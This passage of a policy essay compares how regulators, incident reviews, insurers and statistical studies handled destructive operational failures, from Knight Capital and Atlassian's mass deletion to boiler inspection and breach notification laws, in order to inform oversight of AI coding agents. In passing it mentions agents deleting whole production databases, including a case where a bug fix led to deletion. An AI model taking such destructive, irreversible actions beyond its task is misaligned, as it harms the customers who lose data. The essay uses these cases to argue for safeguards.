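- keep a written description of its controls;
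- review at least once a year whether they work;
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

Knight's staff assessed the company's controls before the deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop an order. In the 2012 certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

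Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used data from a weekend disaster drill to quote live prices. The firm repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not investigate whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. An agent vendor would make the same mistake if it blocked one destructive command after an accident and never looked at what else the agent's credentials allowed.

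The rule described the right safeguards fairly well but did not prevent the loss. The only checks before the accident that the SEC describes are Knight's own. The Moerdijk inspections had the same weakness, with the company checking its own documents. A simple technical limit would have worked better. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have stopped the trading. A harness could apply a similar limit to an agent, for example by halting it when a request to fix one bug leads it to delete a whole database.

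The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule (SEC 2013). The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to Knight's incentive to be careful. The investigation and settlement were more useful. The rule gave the SEC grounds to examine Knight's emails and internal reviews, and the settlement required Knight to pay an independent consultant to review its software releases, trading limits and incident response. The consultant had to send the report to the SEC and Knight at the same time.

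### Regulation SCI

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), its first extensive set of rules for the technology behind US securities markets. The regulation replaced a mostly voluntary inspection programme from 1989. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) lists that programme's limitations and a significant number of system problems at exchanges and other trading venues among the reasons for the change.

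eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014) covers many of the problems seen in the agent accidents. A covered organisation must test every change to its systems before introducing it. It needs backups in more than one region and a plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. It must notify the SEC of a system disruption immediately, send a written description within 24 hours, and later submit a detailed report that estimates who lost money and how much. It must also promptly tell the affected members, or all members if the event is major. Objective and experienced reviewers must examine the systems once a year, and their report goes to the board and the SEC.

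Organisations report events with little or no impact in a short quarterly summary. The SEC therefore learns of minor disruptions without requiring a full report on each, which addresses the worry that a low reporting threshold would give an authority too much paperwork. The SEC says it uses the combined data to find problems that recur across organisations. The filings are confidential, however, so a company outside the scheme learns little from them.

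The scheme covered only 48 organisations in 2024, by the SEC's count, and 35 of them were exchanges, clearing agencies and other self-regulatory bodies. According to Mondaq, the SEC proposed the regulation partly because of Knight's failure but declined to extend it to brokers in general. Brokers are covered only if they run trading venues above a certain size. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out this gap while the regulation was still a proposal. In *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the plan in June 2025 (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). Most brokers therefore remain outside the regulation, though they are still subject to the rule that Knight broke.

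The SEC's 2023 proposal notes that some observers credit the regulation with helping markets cope with the record trading of March 2020. This is weak support because one of those observers, FINRA, is subject to the regulation, and exchanges had commercial reasons to improve their systems anyway.

### TSB and limits on disruption

TSB is a British bank that the Spanish group Banco Sabadell bought in 2015. In April 2018, TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform run by Sabis, Sabadell's IT company. The data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online, some for several weeks, and fraud attacks rose sharply. The failure cost the bank £330 million, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). According to the Financial Conduct Authority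 (FCA) final notice, *TSB Bank plc* (2022), TSB received 225,492 complaints and did not return to normal business until 10 December 2018, more than seven months after the migration.

TSB commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May and published it in November 2019. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the review's conclusion that the system was "neither stable nor complete" and that Sabis was not ready to run it. Directors had asked some pertinent questions but had not asked certain common-sense ones. According to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, Sabis had recommended testing only one of the data centres, to avoid interrupting cash machines. The untested part of the system therefore went live with the rest. TSB's chairman replied that the review did not "paint the full picture".

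Like Knight, TSB failed to meet duties it already had. UK banks had to manage operational risk and supervise their suppliers, and in December 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB £48.65 million for breaching those general duties. The Knight order penalised only the company, but in 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that Sabis was ready.

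The two regulators and the Bank of England opened a discussion of operational resilience in July 2018, less than three months after the migration. The work must have begun before the migration, but TSB's failure became one of the best-known arguments for new rules. The rules took effect in March 2022. Banks, insurers and other covered firms must identify the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or markets. For each service, they must set an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption they could allow before the harm became intolerable. They must then map the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that their services could stay within these tolerances.

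This approach suits data loss because it does not depend on the cause. A bank whose payment records disappear has to restore the service in time whether an engineer, a supplier or an agent deleted them, and nobody has to decide whether the deletion was an "AI incident". But the approach depends heavily on someone thinking of the right scenarios to rehearse. A bank that only rehearses the failure of one data centre will not discover that the same credentials can delete both copies of its data. The EU's DORA places similar duties on financial firms. In the UK the rules apply to an agent's vendor mainly through its contract with the bank, although since January 2025 regulators can also supervise suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical.

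### UniSuper's deleted cloud environment

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost access to its systems on Google Cloud on 2 May 2024 and did not regain full service until 15 May, according to TechSpot. The first explanations were vague. About a week into the outage, iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported a joint statement in which the fund and Google attributed the deletion of the fund's cloud environment to an error in setting up the service.

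Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) followed on 24 May. In early 2023, Google staff had used an internal tool to create a private cloud for UniSuper and had left one field blank. The system defaulted to a one-year term, which nobody at Google knew it would do, and deleted the environment when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent warnings only before deletions that a customer had requested. Two years later, Railway had also protected only the usual way of deleting data. Its dashboard let customers undo a deletion, but its API did not.

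Sources disagree on what saved the data. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* attributes the recovery entirely to a backup with a provider outside Google. Google later said that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. Both kinds of backup may have helped. Google had direct knowledge of its own storage but also an interest in showing that its customer had not needed a competitor. The sources also disagree on how much was deleted. Data Center Dynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription* reports that copies in two geographies were lost, while Google describes one private cloud across two zones of a single region. In both versions, the duplicate that UniSuper kept in case of a local failure was deleted along with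 the original, leaving only copies outside the deleted environment to recover from.

UniSuper's regulator already required pension funds to plan for business continuity and manage their outsourcing. Those duties may have encouraged the extra backups, but a fund with so much to lose had good reason to pay for them anyway. The duties applied to the fund, but the mistake happened at Google, which investigated itself and decided what to publish.

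### GitLab and Atlassian

GitLab hosts code and project management tools for software teams. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers was trying to fix the copying of data from the main database server to a standby. The engineer meant to empty a directory on the standby but emptied the one on the main server instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

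GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the backups then failed one after another. Daily backups had been stopping with an error because the backup tool was too old for the database, and the mail system had rejected the error notifications. GitLab had not turned on its hosting provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. Engineers had already wiped the standby database as part of the repair. The only remaining copy was one an engineer had made for a test six hours earlier, and transferring it from slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the changes made since that copy, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

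GitLab concluded that its backups went untested because nobody was responsible for them. Its list of 15 tasks included hourly snapshots, automatic tests of database restores and an owner for data durability. It focused on recovery rather than on preventing engineers from running dangerous commands, because blocking one command leaves many other ways to lose data. Later database tests by Kaya and colleagues support that priority.

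On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which sells Jira and other tools for organising work, ran a script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion had supplied identifiers for the whole sites instead of for the app, and Atlassian (2022) explains that the API accepted either kind and did not ask for confirmation. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

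Atlassian had taken several of the usual precautions. Colleagues had reviewed the script, but they checked which function it called, not the list of identifiers. A test in the staging environment could not reveal the mistake because those identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites went well, but it used a list made before the mix-up. A gradual release protects customers only if the later stages use the same kind of input as the first. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions used a standard procedure.

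Atlassian could restore one site but had never built a way to restore hundreds at once, so it missed its recovery time target and some customers waited up to 14 days. Almost no data was lost, because backups let it restore most customers to a point five minutes before the deletion. The script had also erased customers' contact details and the web addresses they needed to file a support request, so many of them and Atlassian could not contact each other.

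Neither company had a regulator comparable to the SEC or the FCA for this kind of failure. The GDPR did not yet apply in 2017, but it did in 2022, so Atlassian may have had to notify some business customers of the outage. Atlassian had no duty to publish a technical account.

### Whether voluntary reports do as well

| Case | Duties beforehand | Who investigated | What became public | What the company changed | What other firms had to change |
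|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Market access rule | SEC | Detailed order after 14 months | Had to hire a consultant to review releases, limits and incident response | Exchanges: Regulation SCI. Most brokers: nothing new |
| TSB, 2018 | General duties on risk and outsourcing | Slaughter and May for TSB; two regulators | Review after 19 months; regulators' findings after more than four years | Took direct control of its IT | UK financial firms: operational resilience rules |
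| UniSuper, 2024 | Pension rules on continuity and outsourcing, for the fund only | Google | Short account after three weeks | Google retired the tool and checked other private clouds | No rule tied to this case |
| GitLab, 2017 | Very few | GitLab | Live notes; full postmortem after 10 days | Hourly snapshots; planned restore tests and an owner for data durability | Nothing |
| Atlassian, 2022 | Data protection law | Atlassian | Full review within the month | Blocked bulk deletions; planned a 14-day delay before any site deletion | Nothing |

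GitLab's report is the best evidence for leaving disclosure to companies. GitLab shared its notes during the repair and streamed the work on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers. According to Increment's *The benefits of transparency*, GitLab then made streaming its standard practice for severe outages. This openness let outsiders respond in time to be useful, which a confidential filing to a regulator would not have done. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), published the next day, a developer of the database software described a recently fixed bug that might have contributed.

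Mandatory reports can lack detail too. The number of cyber incidents that US listed companies disclosed rose by 60% after the SEC's disclosure rule took effect in December 2023, but most companies gave few specifics, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). The figures come from the law firm Paul Hastings, which examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies. The rule is meant to tell investors whether an incident will cost money, so it was unlikely to produce reports that engineers could use.

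The voluntary reports are less reassuring because they may not be representative. GitLab and Atlassian sell to software teams, who can judge a technical explanation and tend to reward a frank one. Their accidents are also well known partly because they published so much, and a company that stays silent leaves no report to compare. Cursor and Anthropic made no public statement in the first days after PocketOS lost its database. Google published an account of the UniSuper deletion, but it is brief, and part of it is about the reliability of Google's cloud.

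Even Atlassian was slow to speak publicly. It knew the cause within an hour of the script finishing, but its first broad public message came about 41 hours after the deletions began, and its first detailed explanation took a week. It later admitted that it should have said what it knew before it had all the facts. OpenAI gave Australia a similar explanation for its delay over the Medicare portal. A 24-hour notice like the one in Regulation SCI would have addressed this problem and still allowed a longer report later.

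An outside investigator can also establish facts that a company might prefer to leave out. Knight would have had little reason to publicise the 97 emails, the defective certificate or the $7.5 million loss ten months earlier. GitLab published an equally embarrassing postmortem voluntarily, so companies can be this honest without being compelled. But readers had to trust GitLab to have included everything.

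The cases differ most in what they required of other firms. In its 2022 review, Atlassian explained why an API should not delete data immediately and without a warning. Four years later, Railway's API did that to PocketOS. Railway's engineers could have read the review, but nothing obliged them to compare their own API with it. The UK's resilience rules, by contrast, required every covered firm to test its important services, even if it had never had an accident. A mandatory investigation does not have this effect by itself, as Knight's case shows. The SEC published a thorough order, but most brokers still faced no new requirement.

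No outside body enforces the promises a company makes in a voluntary report, either. Atlassian reported its progress in *PIR update August 2022* (2022) and *PIR update November 2022* (2022), which is more than many companies do. By the second update, it had restricted which services could delete data and rehearsed a large recovery on paper. But the most important protection against a repeat, a 14-day delay before a site is deleted, was still listed as "upcoming" seven months after the accident. Customers could not make Atlassian set a date, whereas Knight had to give the SEC a deadline for adopting its consultant's recommendations.

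## Statistical studies of whether these controls reduced losses

The changes Atlassian and Knight Capital made to their systems after their accidents do not show that accidents became rarer. Showing that requires an estimate of what would have happened without the outside control. The best studies can make this estimate because a law took effect on a known date, or in some US states before others. Insurers have far more data, but they mostly compare customers who have a safeguard with customers who don't, and those groups also differ in other ways.

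### Steamboats before and after federal inspection

The most detailed early figures are about government inspection rather than insurance. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) studied boiler explosions on steamboats on America's western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided the number of explosions by the miles that passengers and crew travelled, which gives the kind of accident rate that public collections of agent accidents lack.

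Congress passed two steamboat safety laws in this period. Langlois and colleagues found that the first, in 1838, had no measurable effect on explosions. It required an inspection every six months but set no criteria for it. Inspectors' only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

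The second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes and license engineers. Explosions then fell sharply. The study's figures imply about 47 from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier trend had continued.

Factors other than inspection may also have reduced explosions. The explosion rate had already fallen by about 80% between the late 1820s and the years just before the second law. Shortly before 1852, boat owners were adopting better water gauges and pumps that kept boilers full while a boat stood at the dock. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode.

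To separate the law's effect from these changes, Langlois and colleagues tested whether a similar drop began in other years. They found no significant drop starting in 1848 or 1850, and weaker ones starting in 1854 and 1856. The law therefore probably caused part of the improvement, but the study did not compare inspected boats with similar uninspected ones. The estimated benefit also shrank, from 77% fewer explosions per mile in 1853 to 42% fewer in 1860. Owners might have adopted many of the same precautions a few years later anyway.

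The contrast between the two laws fits the prediction that inspectors are lenient when their income comes from the people they inspect. But Congress changed the payment method and the test at the same time. Even an honest inspector under the 1838 law would have missed many weak boilers, because looking at a boiler reveals little about how much pressure it can hold.

### Hartford's inspections and the ASME code

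The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections. One of its early monthly reports, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, lists 332 boilers examined in February. Inspectors looked inside some and tested 18 under pressure. They could find physical faults before an explosion and tell the owner what to repair.

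National totals do not show whether this work made boilers safer. Munich Re, Hartford's present owner, puts the rate in the 1850s at almost one explosion every four days, or about 90 a year. Hartford's records list 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and notes that many explosions went unrecorded. Hartford counted 365 in 1897.

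These totals rose during three decades of insurer inspection, but American industry was also installing many more boilers, and Hartford may have been learning of a larger share of explosions. Without a count of boilers in use, the totals cannot show whether inspection worked.

Insurers had better evidence in their own accounts. The actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* states that inspecting insured boilers lowers the loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer pays out in claims. It warns that cutting spending on inspections could greatly increase claims. Inspectors found 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale in 1915, and the paper argues that correcting dangerous defects probably prevented some disastrous explosions.

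That is plausible, since scale can make a boiler's metal overheat. But the loss ratio would also fall if Hartford raised its prices or refused to insure the worst boilers. Refusing them would reduce Hartford's claims, but those boilers would keep running without its insurance. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same age, type and pressure, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

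Massachusetts adopted state boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905. In 1915, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code, which set common rules for materials, construction and testing. Other states later made this private standard compulsory by law.

A simple comparison of explosions before and after 1915 would overstate the code's effect. Steelmakers were also producing more reliable plate, and factories were replacing their steam engines with electric motors supplied by power stations, which left fewer factory boilers to explode. Because states adopted the code at different times, a better study could compare explosions per boiler between states that had adopted it and states that had not. It would need records of boilers in use as well as explosions.

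### Underwriters Laboratories and electrical fires

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were worried about the spread of electric wiring. UL tests samples of a product against a written standard. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may use UL's mark, and UL's inspectors later visit the factory to check that production still matches the tested design. Manufacturers pay for this work, but the insurers who helped establish UL had a strong interest in strict tests because they paid the claims for fire damage.

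UL's long survival and widely recognised mark show that insurers, shops and buyers found it useful, but not how many fires it prevented. Any fall in electrical fires per appliance could have come from UL's tests, the national wiring code that followed in 1897, city inspections, or better fuses and insulation. Manufacturers who submitted their products may also have been more careful than others to begin with.

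The most informative study would compare fires in approved and unapproved products of the same type and age. Investigators would have to identify the appliance that started each fire, and researchers would need to know how many of each model were in use. UL also has an advantage over a certifier of AI agents, because toasters made months after the test are meant to be the same as the one that passed.

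### Breach notification laws

US breach notification laws allow a better comparison than boilers or appliances do. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018. The laws require companies to tell people when somebody may have obtained their personal data. Legislators hoped customers would protect themselves and fear of bad publicity would make companies improve their security.

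The best-known study is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). It used identity theft complaints that consumers sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The published version estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

Romanosky and colleagues explain their method in an earlier draft, which gave an estimate of 5.7%. They compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same six months in states that had not. This removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of national trends. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, other fraud complaints and laws that let people freeze their credit records.

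The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. Measuring complaints per person gives a smaller, less certain fall of about 4%. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports that a version using data only up to 2007 found a fall of 2%. Stricter laws did not seem to work better than weaker ones.

The draft's calculations use all reported identity theft, most of which has causes other than data breaches, such as a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the upper estimate in the published abstract, and the laws affected only those thefts, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean about 16% fewer thefts from breaches. The study also relies on victims' complaints, and a notification law could make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to report it, which would hide some of the benefit. Romanosky and colleagues adjusted for newspaper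 coverage of identity theft, and the result held.

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found a similar average effect using data from a longer period and a different method. For each state that passed a law, the method combines other states into an artificial comparison state whose complaints followed the same path before the law. The estimated effect is the difference in complaints between the two after the law passed. Kesari also estimated the effects of individual provisions.

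| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notification | −9.3% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notification duty also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | About +5% |

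The figures suggest that reports are more effective when they go to bodies that can act on them. A regulator can investigate and a credit agency can watch for fraud, while many consumers ignore the letter they receive. But the method cannot show which of these actions reduced identity theft, and a state that starts requiring notice to its regulator may also start enforcing the law more seriously.

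The 5% increase in the last row could support the European Commission's argument for filtering out minor incidents. Kesari thinks such provisions may be counterproductive. Alternatively, people who receive more letters may check their accounts more often and file more complaints, in which case thefts may not have risen.

Researchers disagree about whether the laws improved companies' security. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used a public list of breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. They found less identity theft in the years up to 2010, in line with the earlier study, but no significant change over the whole period.

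However, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) compared companies as state notification laws took effect and found significantly fewer breaches afterwards, especially at companies that depended heavily on sensitive customer data. Companies covered by a law were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and correct weaknesses in their IT controls.

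A notification law makes more breaches public, so reported breaches can rise even as actual breaches fall. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason. Vaaler and Greenwood's finding is weaker because increased reporting could have hidden a real improvement. Kim and colleagues' finding is less affected, because they found a fall even though the laws should have raised the reported number. Comparisons between states may also miss improvements by national companies. The laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so when California's law took effect in 2003, any company with Californian customers had a reason to improve.

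Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a company after a data breach. In September 2014, Home Depot disclosed that thieves had stolen the details of 56 million payment cards. The study followed debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks. It compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival hardware chain, with 114 that were farther from one, since angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

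The sales estimate's margin of error includes a fall of about 16%, so it can't prove that customers didn't care. The estimate for customer visits is more convincing and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. Both estimates could miss a loss that affected all stores equally, and both cover a single company. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that publicity alone will make a large company careful.

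These laws are the closest precedent for a duty to report agent accidents, but part of their benefit would not carry over. Someone who learns that their card number has leaked can cancel the card before a thief uses it, but notifying a customer that an agent has deleted their database does not bring back the data. The benefit would have to come from vendors improving their products or from warnings to other customers. Even for data breaches, researchers disagree about whether notification laws lead to such improvements, and none of these studies measures the effect of warning other customers.

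### What cyber insurers required after 2019

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand money to unlock it, became more frequent and costly from 2019. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report by Marsh McLennan, the parent group of the insurance broker Marsh, says that insurers responded by making certain safeguards a minimum requirement for cover. Some organisations found it nearly impossible to buy a policy.

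Insurers commonly required multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. An insurance specialist quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Multi-Factor Authentication Is a Must* called it a must-have for cover. Marsh's list of 12 key safeguards also includes tested backups, which can restore data that an agent deletes.

Marsh McLennan matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each safeguard, it divided the share of companies without it that had an incident by the share of companies with it that did. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the safeguard were twice as likely to have an incident.

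| Safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening (automatically enforcing secure settings) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 |
| Installing patches for serious faults within seven days | 2.19 |
| All three MFA measures together | 1.44 |
| MFA for remote logins | 1.25 |
| MFA for administrators | 0.85 |
| MFA for critical data or systems | 0.84 |

These ratios are correlations. In the last two rows, companies with MFA were more likely to have incidents, probably because large companies and those that criminals often attack are more likely to protect their administrators' accounts. MFA itself is very unlikely to increase incidents. Marsh McLennan examined each safeguard separately, so a ratio can reflect any other difference between companies that have the safeguard and those that don't.

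The figure of 5.58 for hardening warrants the same caution, because 96% of the companies had already hardened their systems. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would not have done so. If 2% of the other companies had an incident, the ratio would depend on about four or five incidents among those 40. Companies that lack such a common safeguard may also be badly run in other ways.

The report shows that insurers can learn from claims, as supporters of regulation by insurance expect, but it also suggests that insurers made their demands before they had this evidence. They had usually emphasised MFA, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and limits on powerful accounts. But hardening ranked first in the claims data, a result Marsh McLennan describes as an eye-opener.

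*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of security measures, 11 from industry and seven by academics. Reducing the number of systems open to attack and installing patches quickly were the most consistently effective measures. The results for MFA depended on whether researchers measured accounts or companies. A Microsoft study found that MFA reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%, but the Marsh data show only a modest difference between companies with and without it.

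Incomplete use of MFA could explain much of that gap, because an attacker needs only one account without it. Schwarcz and Wolff say questionnaires can miss such incomplete use. TechIntelPro, summarising a later Marsh McLennan report, says that phishing-resistant MFA reduces the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with standard MFA.

Another result in the review shows that simple comparisons can mislead. 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore encrypted files, so the difference probably arises because organisations with MFA have better security in general, including better backups. Woods and Böhme also warn in *SoK* that simple statistics on security and harm can give spurious results.

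Woods and Seymour conclude that laws requiring particular safeguards are unlikely to reduce risk, because how a company uses a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the 1852 steamboat law required a specific test and explosions fell. Their objection is stronger against requirements that nobody checks. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims data are among the evidence they reviewed.

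None of these figures shows that insurers' demands reduced losses. A fall in claims after insurers tightened their rules could also come from higher deductibles, narrower policies or a change in criminals' targets. A convincing study would compare companies whose insurer imposed a requirement with similar companies whose insurer did not. It would also include companies that lost their cover, because otherwise an insurer could appear to have reduced risk when it had only stopped insuring the riskiest companies.

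Marsh McLennan's study does not estimate the effect of backups, because it covered only safeguards that affect how often incidents happen and left out those that mainly limit the damage. This is the most serious gap for cases where agents delete data, since backups determined whether Replit's and Railway's customers recovered theirs.

### What a study of agent products would need

A study of agents would need many more accidents than the public record contains. In the earlier example, an agent had a 2% chance each year of deleting a company's database, and a safeguard halved it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would have to follow about 2,300 companies with the safeguard and as many without it for a year. Detecting a 6% reduction, like the one in the breach notification study, would take more than 200,000 companies in each group.

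The older studies also depended on conditions that agent products meet only in part.

| Control studied | Type of evidence | What made the study possible | Situation for agent products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspection | Probably causal in part | A basic design that lasted for decades, known mileage, and a test that exposed weak boilers | Models and tools change within months, and public data do not show how much people use agents |
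| Hartford's boiler inspections | Correlation, from the insurer's own accounts | Faults that an inspector could see or measure | Inspectors can check permissions and backups, but not reliably predict a model's choices |
| Breach notification laws | Designed to show causes, with conflicting results | States adopted laws at different times, and one agency collected complaints from all of them | Vendors usually sell the same product in every state, and no comparable series counts deletions |
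| Cyber insurers' requirements | Correlation | Thousands of possible customers, with answers and claims in one place | Insurers could collect the same data if they asked about agents and recorded their role in claims |

AI agent technology is not yet stable, but this matters less for tests of backups and credentials than for tests of a model's behaviour. Much like the steamboat inspectors' pressure test, a restore test puts a system under realistic strain to see whether it holds. Whether a backup can restore a deleted database does not depend on which model deleted it. An inspector can also try an agent's credentials on a copy of the live system to see whether they allow a deletion.

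The new state laws on frontier AI are unlikely to provide a comparison like the one for breach notification. California's law took effect a year before New York's, but the same few developers serve both states. If they change their models because of California's law, customers in New York get the changes too.

Insurers are better placed to run a proper experiment. An insurer with 5,000 customers that use coding agents could pay for the safeguard for a randomly chosen half of them. Random selection would keep the most careful companies from all ending up in one group, so a later difference in deletions between the groups would be good evidence that the safeguard caused it. The insurer would have to ask every customer about deletions, including those too small to claim for, because its claims files would not include cases like Replit's.
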